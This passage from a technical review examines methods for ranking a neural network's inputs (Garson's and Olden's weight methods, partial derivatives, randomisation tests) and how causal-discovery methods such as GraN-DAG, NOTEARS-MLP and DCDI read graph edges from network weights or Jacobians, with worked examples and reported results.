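The weights alone don't support that conclusion. If the output rose by 3.5 for every unit of xₜ₋₁₂ and of xₜ₋₁₃, the network's predictions should have been far worse. The two effects couldn't cancel, because both weights are positive and each value in the series contains fresh noise. No other input had a large enough weight to offset them. More probably, the large weights led into a hidden unit that was saturated over most of the data, and the network may have computed nearly the right function with very misleading weights. Computing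 derivatives, or changing xₜ₋₁₂ and watching the output, would have settled the question.

Repeating the procedure eventually removed both inputs, so the randomisation test improves on reading the scores once. But it only compares a score with the scores that training produces when there is nothing to learn. An input that feeds a saturated unit can therefore still pass, and one with a hump-shaped effect can fail because its contributions through different hidden units offset each other.

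The procedure also takes a lot of computation, since every shuffle requires training another network. Song and Li consider this usually impractical for neural networks. They instead add simulated irrelevant inputs to the network and see how highly these score. They then remove low-scoring inputs until the estimated share of irrelevant ones among those left falls below a target. In one simulation with 784 inputs, of which 64 mattered, their method kept about 62 of the 64 and about 7 irrelevant ones, close to the target share of 10%.

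Song and Li's method uses derivatives, but its results still depend on what the network has learned. In a harder simulation, the two classes differed only in how widely 64 of the inputs varied. The initial network misclassified 49% of the test cases, hardly better than guessing, and the procedure kept only 23 of the 64. They attribute the loss of the other 41 to the early rounds, when the network had not yet learned which inputs mattered.

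### Rankings that change with each training run

Training starts from random weights, so two networks with the same architecture and data can end up with different weights and give different rankings. De Oña and Garrido (2014) measured this variation in *Extracting the contribution of independent variables in neural network models*, using data from 858 bus passengers in Granada, Spain, who had rated 12 aspects of the service and its overall quality. They trained 50 networks for each hidden-layer size from 1 to 30 units. Six units gave the lowest average error, so they applied four methods to all 50 networks of that size.

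With Olden's method and partial derivatives, almost any aspect could score anywhere from 0% to 100% of the top score, depending on the network. Partial derivatives varied most. The profile and perturb methods gave somewhat narrower ranges for certain aspects: bus frequency always scored above 70% by the profile method, for instance, and cleanliness always below 50%. De Oña and Garrido's remedy is to average the scores over all 50 networks before ranking. Some of their averages are:

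| Aspect | Profile | Perturb | Olden | Partial derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Speed | 78 | 64 | 76 | 73 |
| Information | 64 | 43 | 67 | 71 |
| Safety | 53 | 33 | 51 | 48 |
| Accessibility | 17 | 8 | 15 | 37 |
| Cleanliness | 3 | 7 | 27 | 44 |

All four methods now agree on the top three inputs and broadly agree on the bottom of the ranking. The percentages they assign still differ widely, and de Oña and Garrido say that an expert must judge which are most plausible. They recommend partial derivatives least because the results vary.

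That recommendation assumes that variability is a fault of the method, but the networks themselves may differ. If passengers who like the frequency also tend to like the speed, one network can rely mainly on the frequency rating and another on the speed rating while both predict equally well. A method that ranked the inputs the same way for both networks would be wrong about at least one of them. Averaging helps someone who wants to know what matters to passengers, but not someone who has to explain one particular network.

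The profile method, however, also measures how the trained function behaves, and its results varied less for some aspects. It measures how much the output changes over an input's whole range, much like a finite-change effect. Slopes at individual data points may vary more between training runs than the overall response does.

### Objections and continued use

Both weight formulas omit the network's biases and activation functions. Modellers also usually rescale inputs before training, and *Normalization Influence on ANN-Based Models Performance* criticises weight-based methods for ignoring the scaling factors. Derivatives with respect to a rescaled input have the same limitation. If the modeller divided an input by its standard deviation, dividing its Olden score or derivative by that standard deviation converts it back to the original units.

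Garson's algorithm was also designed for small networks. The Garson function in NeuralNetTools, a package for the statistical language R, accepts only one hidden layer and one output, according to R-universe's manual, *Package 'NeuralNetTools'*. R Documentation's *olden {NeuralNetTools}* states that the package's Olden function accepts any number of hidden layers. *Survival prediction models since liver transplantation* adapts Garson's algorithm to two hidden layers, but notes that the method doesn't show whether an input raises or lowers the risk.

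Both methods remain in use well outside ecology. *Modeling the relationship between residents' happiness and human settlement quality* applies Garson's algorithm and gives its key advantage as needing no additional training, though derivatives don't need any either. The paper also prints yet another formula under Garson's name, which uses the squares and absolute values of the weights.

*A novel MOF-based electrochemical sensor for simultaneous quantification of nitrophenols* applies Garson's algorithm to a network that estimates the concentrations of two similar chemicals from two electric currents, one for each chemical. By this measure, each chemical's own current matters more for estimating that chemical, which is plausible. In the first three hidden units listed for one chemical, every route from its own current has a positive sign and every route from the other current has a negative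 one. The network may be using the second current to correct for interference, but the algorithm's percentages leave out the signs that suggest this.

Users of Olden's method tend to be more cautious. *Exploring machine learning strategies for predicting cardiovascular disease risk factors* applies the method to a multi-layer network trained on gene activity and other molecular data. The paper calls the method reliable but says no method for ranking a network's inputs is a gold standard. As partial support for its ranking, it reports that genes linked to blood pressure in earlier research scored relatively high.

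Rodríguez-García and Cárdenas-Montes applied both weight methods to forecasts of radon levels in an underground physics laboratory. Their network had 12 weekly measurements as inputs and 55 hidden ReLU units, and they trained it ten times. Both methods ranked the most recent week first, but Olden's scores fell more steeply for earlier weeks. Repeating the last week's value gave a typical error of 11.42, not much worse than the network's 10.51, which independently supports ranking that week first. There is no comparable evidence to show which method is right about the earlier weeks.

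Computing derivatives has become routine. In *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, Koenen and Wright (2023) call gradient-based methods the fastest and most straightforward way to interpret a network, because deep-learning software already computes gradients during training. They also warn that gradients can fluctuate sharply in nonlinear networks.

Any of these rankings is only as informative about the ecosystem as the model behind it. Özesmi and colleagues describe one of their own models that scored 0.746 on its training data, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.663 after a statistical correction for overfitting, but only 0.511 on independent data. Even a perfectly accurate account of which inputs that network used would have revealed almost nothing about the species.

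## GraN-DAG: path products replaced by an averaged Jacobian

GraN-DAG, the causal-graph method for which Lachapelle and colleagues introduced the connectivity matrix, uses both weights and derivatives. During training, it uses path products to keep the graph free of cycles. At the end, it uses an averaged Jacobian to determine which arrows to delete, because its designers concluded that path products were a poor guide to which inputs a network uses.

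### One network per variable

GraN-DAG trains one network for each of the d variables. Network j takes all the other variables as inputs and outputs the parameters of a probability distribution for variable j. In the main experiments, this distribution is Gaussian. The network outputs its mean, and the method learns a separate variance for each variable that doesn't depend on the inputs. By default, each network has two hidden layers of ten units and uses the leaky ReLU activation function, which has a small positive slope below zero, where an ordinary ReLU is flat.

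Training maximises the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability density that the networks assign to the data. On its own, this would produce arrows in both directions. If rainfall drives a river's level, the level also helps to predict rainfall, so each variable's network would use the other variable as an input. The method therefore needs a condition, stated in terms of the networks' weights, that rules out cycles.

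GraN-DAG collects the connectivity entries of all the networks in a single d × d table A. The entry Aᵢⱼ is the sum of the path products from input i to all outputs of network j, and it represents the strength of the arrow from i to j. The diagonal is zero. As with any connectivity entry, if Aᵢⱼ = 0, then network j ignores variable i.

### Ruling out cycles with a matrix exponential

GraN-DAG takes its condition from NOTEARS, a 2018 method for linear relationships:

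h = Tr exp(A) − d = 0

The matrix exponential is the series I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …, and the trace Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The i-th diagonal entry of Aᵏ is the sum of the strengths of all k-arrow routes from variable i back to itself, where a route's strength is the product of its arrows' strengths. The identity matrix I contributes d to the trace, so subtracting d leaves a weighted sum of the strengths of all cycles. No entry of A is negative, so this sum is zero only if every cycle contains an arrow of strength zero.

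With two variables and arrows of strength 0.5 and 0.4 in opposite directions, h is about 0.20. Shrinking either arrow to zero brings h to zero, and the choice between them depends on which removal lowers the likelihood less.

GraN-DAG uses absolute weights to prevent positive and negative terms from cancelling. With signed weights, the path sum can be zero for an input that the network uses. NOTEARS squares its regression coefficients before applying the acyclicity condition for the same reason, because positive and negative cycles could otherwise offset each other and give a trace of d for a graph that still has cycles.

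An augmented Lagrangian method enforces the condition gradually during training. It subtracts λh + (μ/2)h² from the log-likelihood, starting with λ = 0 and μ = 0.001. In each round, it trains until the objective stops improving on held-out data, then adds μh to λ. If h has not fallen by at least a tenth since the previous round, it also multiplies μ by ten. Training ends when h is at most 10⁻⁸, which takes about ten minutes for 20 variables and about four hours for 100.

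The exponential gives long cycles very little weight. A ring of k arrows, each of strength 1, adds only about 1/(k − 1)! to h, which for ten arrows is less than 0.000003. The gradient that should break such a ring is correspondingly weak. According to *Analytic DAG Constraints for Differentiable DAG Learning* (2025), later researchers identified vanishing gradients as a main problem in NOTEARS and its descendants. They proposed conditions based on geometric series, which don't divide by factorials, and on log-determinants. *Stable Differentiable Causal Discovery* (2023) uses another replacement for the exponential and reports scaling to thousands of variables.

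### Masks and leftover cycles

Training brings h close to zero but not exactly to zero, so many entries of A end up tiny instead of zero. When an entry Aᵢⱼ falls below 0.0001 during training, GraN-DAG applies a mask that multiplies input i of network j by zero. Gradient descent doesn't change the masks, so the arrow from i to j doesn't return.

The stopping rule allows only some cycles to remain. A pair of opposite arrows adds at least the product of their strengths to h. If the mask had removed neither arrow, that product would be at least 10⁻⁸, so the rule excludes practically all such pairs. A cycle of three arrows adds at least half the product of its strengths, so that product is at most 2 × 10⁻⁸ and the weakest arrow has a strength of at most 0.0027.

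To break the remaining cycles, GraN-DAG deletes arrows, weakest first, until no cycles are left. Huawei's *Source code for castle.algorithms.gradient.gran_dag.torch.gran_dag* (2021), an independent implementation, does this by raising a single cut-off through the list of distinct scores. The final cut-off removes every arrow below it, including any that were never part of a cycle, and keeps every arrow above it, however little it contributes to the prediction.

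### Why the last step doesn't use path products

In an appendix, Lachapelle and colleagues reject A, the obvious score for this last step, because of cancellation and saturation. The hand-worked network illustrated both problems.

GraN-DAG's default networks are more prone to cancellation than to saturation. A leaky ReLU that receives a negative sum still passes on a small fraction of each change, so it weakens a route without blocking it. Full saturation requires an activation function such as the sigmoid, which Huawei's implementation offers as an option.

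The replacement is a table of averaged derivatives. Writing pⱼ for the density that network j assigns to the observed value of variable j, given the other variables,

𝒥ᵢⱼ = E |∂pⱼ/∂xᵢ|

This differs from the mean absolute Jacobian defined earlier only in that it differentiates the likelihood of the target instead of the network's output. This helps when a network has several outputs. For a dataset of protein measurements, Lachapelle and colleagues also tried a version in which each network predicts the variance as well as the mean. An input that affects only the target's variance does not change the predicted mean, but it does change the density, so 𝒥 can detect it.

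### What the likelihood Jacobian ranks

With Gaussian noise of constant variance, 𝒥 reduces to something familiar. Let μⱼ(x) be the predicted mean and r = xⱼ − μⱼ(x) the residual. Suppose that the model fits correctly, so that r is Gaussian noise with variance s², independent of the inputs. The density is

pⱼ = exp(−r²/2s²) / (s√(2π))

Input i enters only through the mean, so the chain rule gives

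∂pⱼ/∂xᵢ = pⱼ · (r/s²) · ∂μⱼ/∂xᵢ

The first two factors depend only on the residual and the third only on the inputs. Because these are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

𝒥ᵢⱼ = (1/s²) · E[pⱼ|r|] · E|∂μⱼ/∂xᵢ|

The middle term is the integral of |r| times the squared density. The squared density is exp(−r²/s²)/(2πs²), and the integral of |r| exp(−r²/s²) is s², so the term equals 1/(2π). Therefore

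𝒥ᵢⱼ = E|∂μⱼ/∂xᵢ| / (2πs²)

If one differentiates the log-likelihood instead, the factor pⱼ drops out of the chain rule. The average of |r| for Gaussian noise is s√(2/π), which gives

E|∂ log pⱼ/∂xᵢ| = √(2/π) · E|∂μⱼ/∂xᵢ| / s

For a single target variable, s is the same for every input, so both versions rank the inputs as the mean absolute derivative of the predicted mean does. Across targets, the noise can vary. In the paper's main simulations, variables with parents have noise variances from 0.4 to 0.8, so two arrows with equally steep slopes can differ by a factor of 2 in likelihood score, or 1.4 in log-likelihood score, only because one target is noisier. GraN-DAG can't avoid comparing arrows with different targets, because the arrows in a cycle all point to different variables.

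A two-variable example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose X has variance 1 and Y = 2X + noise, where the noise also has variance 1, and we train both networks without a constraint against cycles. The best prediction of Y from X has slope 2 and residual variance 1, and the best prediction of X from Y has slope 0.4 and residual variance 0.2. The last two columns repeat the calculation with Y recorded in units ten times as large, such as centimetres instead of millimetres.

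| Score | X → Y | Y → X | X → Y, larger unit | Y → X, larger unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute derivative of the mean | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Likelihood version | 0.32 | 0.32 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Log-likelihood version | 1.6 | 0.71 | 1.6 | 7.1 |

The likelihood version gives a tie in both units, which is reasonable because both directions fit linear data with Gaussian noise of unknown variance equally well. The other two scores rank the true direction higher in the original units and the false one higher after the change, even though changing units added no information about causes. The likelihood version is still affected by units, because the larger unit multiplies both its scores by ten. In a bigger graph, this would move arrows into and out of Y up the ranking.

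GraN-DAG's training normally removes pairs of opposite arrows before it computes any Jacobian, so the choice matters mainly for longer cycles. Standardising the variables first would remove the dependence on units, but Huawei's implementation doesn't do this by default. The published formula uses the likelihood, but implementations probably use its logarithm, because training computes log-likelihoods anyway, as Huawei's code does, and calculating raw densities separately would be extra work. Anyone comparing these scores across targets should check which version their software computes.

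### How much the Jacobian step contributes

Lachapelle and colleagues write that ranking arrows by 𝒥 gave better results than ranking them by A, and they use 𝒥 in their reported results. But they give no figures for the difference, and their ablation experiments, which remove parts of the method to see what each contributes, vary other steps.

The choice of ranking probably makes only a modest difference. By the time GraN-DAG uses a ranking, each remaining three-arrow cycle contains an arrow that is very weak by path products. Path products bound the derivative from above, so that arrow's derivative is also small. Either ranking should therefore break these cycles at a low cut-off. The rankings would differ mainly in which other arrows fall below the cut-off, and there 𝒥 has the advantage of deleting inputs whose routes cancel.

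The ablations do show how little the cycle-breaking step settles. They concern ten simulated datasets with 50 variables and about 50 true arrows each, and they vary two steps that surround the training:

- Neighbour selection comes first. An ensemble of randomised decision trees predicts each variable from the others, and only variables whose importance exceeds 0.75 times the average remain as possible parents.
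- Pruning comes last. An additive regression predicts each variable from its remaining parents, and the method deletes every parent with a p-value above 0.001.

| Version | SHD | SID | Training loss | Loss on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither step | 1086.8 | 31.6 | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| Neighbour selection only | 540.4 | 17.4 | 0.52 | 1.16 |
| Pruning only | 11.8 | 39.7 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Both steps | 6.1 | 29.3 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
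| Neither step, but a cut-off of 0.3 on A | 29.4 | 85.6 | | |

The loss is the negative log-likelihood, so lower is better.

Without the two extra steps, GraN-DAG made about 1,087 mistakes on graphs with 50 variables. The true graphs have only about 50 arrows, so at most about 50 of the mistakes can be missing or reversed arrows, and more than 1,000 must be superfluous ones. An acyclic graph with 50 variables can have at most 1,225 arrows, so GraN-DAG had kept most of the arrows it could.

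This follows from the training objective. NOTEARS penalises the size of its coefficients, but GraN-DAG has no penalty on the number or strength of arrows. Only the condition against cycles discourages arrows, and it doesn't affect those that run from an earlier variable to a later one. The final deletion step stops once no cycles remain, and isn't meant for determining which of the remaining arrows are real.

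Yet the SID was only 31.6 out of a possible 2,450. Extra arrows alone don't raise the SID, so the low value means that GraN-DAG had put the variables in nearly the right causal order, although it had done little to determine which arrows should exist.

### Ranking arrows and deciding which exist

The cut-off of 0.3 was meant to solve the second problem with path products. Lachapelle and colleagues chose that value because NOTEARS and another neural method, DAG-GNN, use it by default. The cut-off removed most of the false arrows and lowered the SHD to 29.4, but the SID rose from 31.6 to 85.6. Deleting arrows can't reverse any, so the increase must come from deleting true arrows that scored below 0.3. After the cut-off, the SID had a standard deviation of 46 across datasets, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

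Pruning produced fewer mistakes overall and a smaller rise in SID. It tests against the data whether each parent improves a regression by more than chance would explain, without using weights or derivatives. A ranking can put most true arrows near the top without showing where they end. The scale of A also depends on how the network happens to distribute its weights, so there is no reason to expect 0.3 to be the right cutoff for every network.

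A cut-off on 𝒥 instead of A would have excluded inputs whose routes cancel, but it might still have kept many superfluous inputs, because the losses in the table suggest that many of them did affect the predictions. The experimenters computed these losses by keeping each version's graph and retraining the networks from scratch without the condition on cycles. With neither extra step, the loss was 0.36 on the training data and 1.44 on held-out data, because the networks were using the extra inputs to fit noise.

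In describing how they compared settings, Lachapelle and colleagues also say that they retrain their networks after pruning because some of the removed inputs play an important role in the learned function. A large Jacobian entry would be correct for those inputs, so pruning them discards inputs the network uses rather than correcting a misreading of the network.

GraN-DAG's good overall results therefore owe a lot to a step that it borrowed from CAM, an older method that models each variable as a sum of separate functions of its parents. On simulated graphs with 50 variables and about 50 arrows, the two methods performed almost equally:

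| Method | SHD | SID |
|---|---|---|
| GraN-DAG | 5.1 | 22.4 |
| CAM | 4.3 | 22.0 |
| DAG-GNN | 49.2 | 304.4 |
| NOTEARS | 62.8 | 327.3 |

An empty graph would have an SHD of about 50 on these data, so NOTEARS did worse than proposing no arrows, which is unsurprising for a linear method on nonlinear data. The borrowed steps, neighbour selection and pruning, don't explain the whole gap, because NOTEARS and DAG-GNN still had an SHD near 50 and an SID above 300 when given the same steps. Pruning can only delete arrows, so it needs a graph that already contains the right ones, and GraN-DAG's training produced such a graph.

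This advantage grew with more data. On denser graphs of 50 variables and about 200 arrows, GraN-DAG had an SID of 453 with 10,000 samples, compared with 808 for CAM, while both had an SHD of about 66.

GraN-DAG did much worse on real data. The protein dataset has 11 variables, and its usual reference graph has 17 arrows. GraN-DAG's SHD was 13, only four better than an empty graph's, and its SID was 47 out of 110, slightly worse than NOTEARS's 44. Lachapelle and colleagues suggest that the simulated data satisfied assumptions under which the observations determine the graph, and that the protein data may not.

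### Learning the arrows separately from the weights

Later methods avoid having to read the graph from the network by giving the graph its own parameters. *Masked Gradient-Based Causal Structure Learning* (2019) multiplies each network input by a learned number between 0 and 1. It computes this number by adding random noise to a trainable score, dividing the sum by a small constant called the temperature, and applying a sigmoid. At a low temperature the result is almost always close to 0 or 1, so the exact choice of cut-off matters much less.

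*Differentiable Causal Discovery from Interventional Data* (Brouillard, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2020) develops this idea into DCDI, which can also use data from experiments that alter some of the variables. Each possible arrow from i to j has a parameter αᵢⱼ, whose sigmoid is the probability that the arrow is present. At each training step, DCDI samples a graph from these probabilities, hides the inputs that the graph leaves out, and computes the likelihood. The objective subtracts a penalty λ for every arrow, and the NOTEARS condition applies to the table of probabilities instead of a table of path products.

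What this does to an arrow follows from the objective. Apart from the condition on cycles, and with the networks' weights held fixed, the expected score changes with the arrow's probability at the rate

(average log-likelihood with input i) − (average log-likelihood without it) − λ

So the probability rises if including the input improves the fit by more than λ, and falls otherwise. Training therefore includes a finite-change test. This test would treat each input correctly in the four-input network worked by hand, provided the target follows that network's output. Hiding x₁ or x₃ by setting it to zero leaves the output unchanged, so only the penalty affects the probability and the arrow disappears. Hiding the yes/no input x₄ changes the output by 1, even though its derivative is almost zero at every data point.

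DCDI has a mathematical guarantee too. Brouillard and colleagues prove that the graph with the best possible score is either the true graph or one that the available experiments can't distinguish from it. The proof assumes unlimited data, sufficiently flexible networks, a small enough penalty, no hidden common causes and faithfulness, which means roughly that every dependence in the graph shows up in the data. If the experiments include one on each variable separately, the best-scoring graph is the true one.

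### When an accurate reading gives the wrong graph

In *Since Faithfulness Fails*, Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) tested how well such scores can perform with limited data. They used only five variables, few enough to score every possible acyclic graph and choose the best. For each variable and each possible set of parents, they trained three networks and averaged their results, which took 240 networks per dataset.

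This procedure sets which inputs each network receives, so they don't have to be inferred from weights or averaged derivatives. The search always finds the best-scoring graph, and the networks had the same architecture as the ones that generated the data. If misreading which inputs a network uses were the main obstacle, the procedure should have recovered nearly every graph.

It didn't. Across 90 datasets, with 2,500 or 8,000 samples each, the average distance from the true graph was just under 2, in graphs that averaged about 8.4 edges. Almost a quarter of the edges were wrong. This count already ignores the direction of any arrow that the data can't determine. The number of graphs recovered completely also levelled off:

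| Samples | Graphs recovered, out of 90 |
|---|---|
| 80 | 6 |
| 250 | 26 |
| 2,500 | 34 |
| 8,000 | 35 |

Olko and colleagues attribute the errors to near-violations of faithfulness. These resemble cancellation inside a network, except that the effects that cancel are between the real variables. Suppose X lowers M by one unit, M raises Y by one unit, and X also raises Y directly by one unit. The two effects of X on Y cancel, so X and Y are independent. A network that predicts Y from X and M would correctly use both inputs. But if all the noise is Gaussian, a graph with only two arrows, from X to M and from Y to M, fits the data exactly as well as the true graph with three, so a penalty on the number of arrows favours the wrong graph.

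Exact cancellation of this kind is very unlikely, but near-cancellation has the same effect if the dataset is too small to reveal the remaining dependence. To measure how common near-cancellation is, they estimated for each dataset the correlation threshold that best separates real from absent dependences. The threshold was around 0.2 for datasets whose graphs the method recovered from 20 samples, and below 0.05 for all those that needed 8,000. For random graphs with only six variables and few arrows, about half of the simulated distributions had at least one real dependence weaker than 0.03.

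The same team also compared four practical methods on identical data. With five variables, DCDI's average distance from the true graph was 5.7, about three times that of the exhaustive search, so poor optimisation adds to the error. With 30 variables, DCDI's distance was 45.9, the lowest of the four.

It is still unclear how general the limit is. The first version of the paper states that neural networks cannot reliably distinguish real causal relationships from absent ones in finite data. In the published abstract, Olko and colleagues attribute the problem more narrowly to unavoidable errors in estimating likelihood scores and to methods that penalise the likelihood. The exhaustive test used only small random graphs and observational data. Experiments could separate many of the graphs that are nearly tied on observational data. In the example above, setting M from outside would change Y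 under the true graph but not under the false one.

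## NOTEARS-MLP: connections read from the first layer

Zheng and colleagues developed NOTEARS-MLP at about the same time as GraN-DAG. Both methods train one network per variable and rule out cycles with the NOTEARS condition, but NOTEARS-MLP measures the strength of an arrow differently. It defines strength using a derivative but computes the norm of the first-layer weights instead. A zero norm guarantees a zero derivative, but otherwise the two can differ widely.

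### From a derivative to a first-layer norm

In the original, linear NOTEARS, the strength of the arrow from k to j is a regression coefficient. A nonlinear function has no single coefficient, so Zheng and colleagues use the L2 norm of the partial derivative:

Wₖⱼ = √( ∫ (∂fⱼ/∂xₖ)² dx )

This norm is zero exactly when fⱼ does not depend on xₖ. It resembles the mean absolute Jacobian, but it squares the derivative instead of taking its absolute value, and it integrates over all possible inputs instead of averaging over a data distribution. As Waxman and colleagues point out, integrating over all inputs gives weight to regions with practically no data and makes the norm infinite even for a linear function.

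Sigmoid networks have the same problem. A sigmoid unit's slope stays constant when the input moves any distance in a direction that leaves the unit's weighted sum unchanged. So with one hidden layer and at least two inputs, the norm is either zero or infinite. The definition determines whether an arrow exists but doesn't give a usable measure of its strength.

NOTEARS-MLP never computes the integral. It uses the first-layer norm of input k in network j as Wₖⱼ, and trains the networks by minimising

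prediction error + λ · (sum of the absolute first-layer weights)

on the condition that the table of first-layer norms contains no cycles.

The method's main advantage is that it takes less computation. It needs only one layer of weights however deep the network is, whereas the computation for GraN-DAG's path products grows with depth. With 40 variables, about 80 arrows and 1,000 samples, NOTEARS-MLP took just under five minutes. DAG-GNN took about twelve minutes, and GSGES, a search method with a kernel-based measure of dependence, took 106.

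Zheng and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that forcing an input's first-layer weights to zero doesn't reduce a network's ability to express functions that don't depend on that input.

### What Proposition 1 says

Among the functions that a given network architecture can compute, those that don't depend on input k are exactly the ones it can compute with every first-layer weight from k set to zero (Proposition 1).

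Half of the proof is immediate, because a network with no weights from k can't respond to it. For the other half, start with any network whose output doesn't depend on input k:

1. Setting input k to zero leaves the output unchanged.
2. Setting input k to zero affects the first hidden layer exactly as setting the weights from k to zero would.
3. So a second network, with those weights set to zero and all others unchanged, computes the same function.

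The proof constructs a second network and doesn't show that the first one's weights were zero. For example, with σ for the sigmoid, the network

f(x) = σ(x₂) + σ(3x₁) − σ(3x₁)

depends only on x₂, but the first-layer norm of x₁ is √18, or about 4.2. Replacing both 3s with zeros gives the second network.

Zheng and colleagues state only that, for a single network, a zero column of first-layer weights implies a zero derivative. *Causal Mechanism Estimation in Multi-Sensor Systems Across Multiple Domains* (2025) repeats the result correctly, in one direction, but other papers state it as an equivalence. Yi, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios*, write that Zheng and colleagues proved a network to be independent of an input "if and only if" its first-layer column is entirely zero. Waxman and colleagues call the same equivalence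 an exact analytic result, in a paper that otherwise criticises first-layer norms. Deng, Bello and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing NOTEARS Objectives via Topological Swaps*, define an arrow's strength as a derivative norm and require it to be zero exactly when the arrow's parameters are zero. The example shows that first-layer weights don't meet that requirement.

### What the sparsity penalty adds

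For a network trained with the sparsity penalty, however, the "if and only if" version is nearly right. Suppose a network ignores input k but has nonzero first-layer weights from it. Multiplying those weights by 0.99 has the same effect as multiplying the input by 0.99, so the output and the prediction error don't change. But the penalty falls, and the measure of cycles can't rise. The original weights were therefore not a local minimum, and training should shrink them until they reach zero.

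The same reasoning applies to the four-input network worked by hand if we train it further on its own outputs with a small penalty. Shrinking the weights from x₁, whose routes cancel, or from x₃, whose unit is saturated, leaves the output unchanged over the allowed range, so these weights should go to zero. Shrinking the weights from x₂ or from the yes/no input x₄ eventually changes the output, so these should stay nonzero. We could then classify all four inputs correctly by checking which first-layer weights are zero, whereas the mean absolute Jacobian did not classify them all correctly.

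Zheng and colleagues also chose an optimiser that can set weights to exactly zero. They write each weight as the difference of two non-negative numbers, both of which can be exactly zero.

This defence covers only norms that are exactly zero. A cut-off depends on the size of the nonzero norms, which rescaling between layers can change. The published penalty applies only to the first layer, so it favours shrinking that layer and enlarging the later ones. In a ReLU network, this could continue until a fixed cut-off deleted every arrow.

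The sigmoid units in NOTEARS-MLP, like the tanh units in the hand-worked network, only partly prevent a large outgoing weight from offsetting a small first-layer weight. With a first-layer weight of 0.1 and an outgoing weight of 40, the output near zero input still rises almost one for one with the input.

The acyclicity condition has the same weakness because it also uses first-layer norms. If two opposite arrows each have a slope of 1 but a norm of 0.01, NOTEARS-MLP squares the norms before checking for cycles, so its measure of cycles is about 10⁻⁸. Yi and colleagues list stopping tolerances for NOTEARS between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁰. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, training could stop with the cycle intact, and a cut-off would then delete both arrows, including the true one.

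Training probably doesn't often go that far. It would have to build up outgoing weights of 40 or 400 for a small reduction in the penalty. At λ = 0.01, reducing a weight from 0.3 to 0.1 lowers the penalty by only 0.002. If training routinely went that far, NOTEARS-MLP would lose most true arrows at its cut-off, and its results would be much worse than they are.

### Results on simulated and protein data

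Zheng and colleagues tested networks with one hidden layer of 10 sigmoid units. The simulated graphs had 10, 20 or 40 variables and an average of one, two or four arrows per variable, with 200 or 1,000 samples. They generated the data in four ways:

- sums of smooth random functions, one for each parent
- smooth random functions of all the parents together
- index models, which apply tanh, cosine and sine to weighted sums of the parents
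- random networks with 100 sigmoid hidden units.

NOTEARS-MLP had the lowest SHD across a wide range of settings, especially on index models and random networks. It has an advantage on the random networks because they are similar to the networks it fits. GSGES did better than NOTEARS-MLP on smooth functions of all the parents together, and CAM did better on both kinds of smooth function. NOTEARS-MLP matched or beat CAM after neighbour selection and pruning were added, two steps from CAM that GraN-DAG also uses.

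One of the hardest settings had 40 variables, about 160 arrows and only 200 samples. When random networks generated the data, NOTEARS-MLP found 57% of the true arrows, and 18% of the arrows it proposed were false. Its SHD was 88, compared with 122 for GSGES. When sums of smooth functions generated the data, the two methods were about equal, with an SHD of 124 for NOTEARS-MLP and 121 for GSGES.

On the protein dataset, which has 7,466 samples, NOTEARS-MLP predicted 13 arrows and had an SHD of 16, compared with 22 for linear NOTEARS and 19 for DAG-GNN. Seven of the 13 arrows matched the reference graph, three were reversed and three were extra. An SHD of 16 therefore implies that ten arrows were missing and that the reference graph had 20. The reference graph used for GraN-DAG had 17, so the two methods' scores aren't directly comparable. Both methods scored four better than an empty graph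 would on the same reference graph.

### Where the 0.3 cut-off comes from

Training leaves weak cycles behind, as in GraN-DAG, and noise in a finite dataset gives many irrelevant inputs small nonzero weights. These methods use a cut-off to remove both.

The usual value, 0.3, comes from linear NOTEARS. Its simulations use true coefficients between 0.5 and 2 in size, so 0.3 lies between zero and the smallest true coefficient. Ng, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization*, object that this choice may assume prior knowledge of the coefficients, which would make comparisons with older search methods somewhat unfair.

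They tested the cut-off on linear data with 15 variables and about 15 arrows, multiplying the usual range of coefficients by factors from 0.25 to 1.25. With 100 samples, a cut-off of about 0.3 helped every method because it removed false arrows caused by noise. With a million samples, it made the results worse when the true coefficients were small. At a factor of 0.25, the coefficients lie between 0.125 and 0.5, so a cut-off of 0.3 deletes about 47% of the true arrows even if the estimates are perfect. At a factor of 0.5, it deletes about 7%.

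A very low cut-off was not always better. These are the average SHDs with a million samples and a cut-off of 0.05. GOLEM is a related linear method that maximises a likelihood and penalises cycles instead of forbidding them.

| Size of true coefficients | NOTEARS | GOLEM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 to 0.5 | 2.10 | 0.57 |
| 0.25 to 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.375 to 1.5 | 1.17 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 to 2 | 2.73 | 0 |
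| 0.625 to 2.5 | 4.43 | 0.33 |

For coefficients between 0.5 and 2, raising the cut-off to 0.2 reduced NOTEARS's SHD from 2.73 to 0.43. Sampling noise is negligible with a million samples, so Ng and colleagues suggest that the extra false arrows appeared because training settled on a poor solution. The best cut-off depends on the sample size, the size of the true effects and how well the optimiser worked, but a user knows only the sample size in advance.

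The sparsity penalty can push coefficients below the cut-off. Because it penalises absolute values, it shrinks large coefficients as much as small ones. For instance, in a linear regression with one standardised input, a penalty of 0.1 lowers a coefficient of 0.35 to 0.25, which is below the cut-off. Ng and colleagues tried two alternatives, SCAD and MCP, which shrink large coefficients less. Both noticeably improved NOTEARS and GOLEM in most settings, especially on graphs with many arrows.

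All of this applies to linear models, where each entry in the table is a regression coefficient. In NOTEARS-MLP, each entry is a first-layer norm with no fixed relation to the size of an effect, so there is no equivalent of the gap between 0 and 0.5. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that using the same cut-off and penalty everywhere was suboptimal and that other values gave substantially better results in some settings.

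### Changing the units of the data

Recording an input in units ten times as large makes its values ten times smaller, so its first-layer weights must be ten times larger for the network to compute the same function. A norm of 0.05 becomes 0.5 and exceeds a cut-off of 0.3, although the relationship is the same. The larger weights also increase the penalty. Changing the target's units requires only different output weights.

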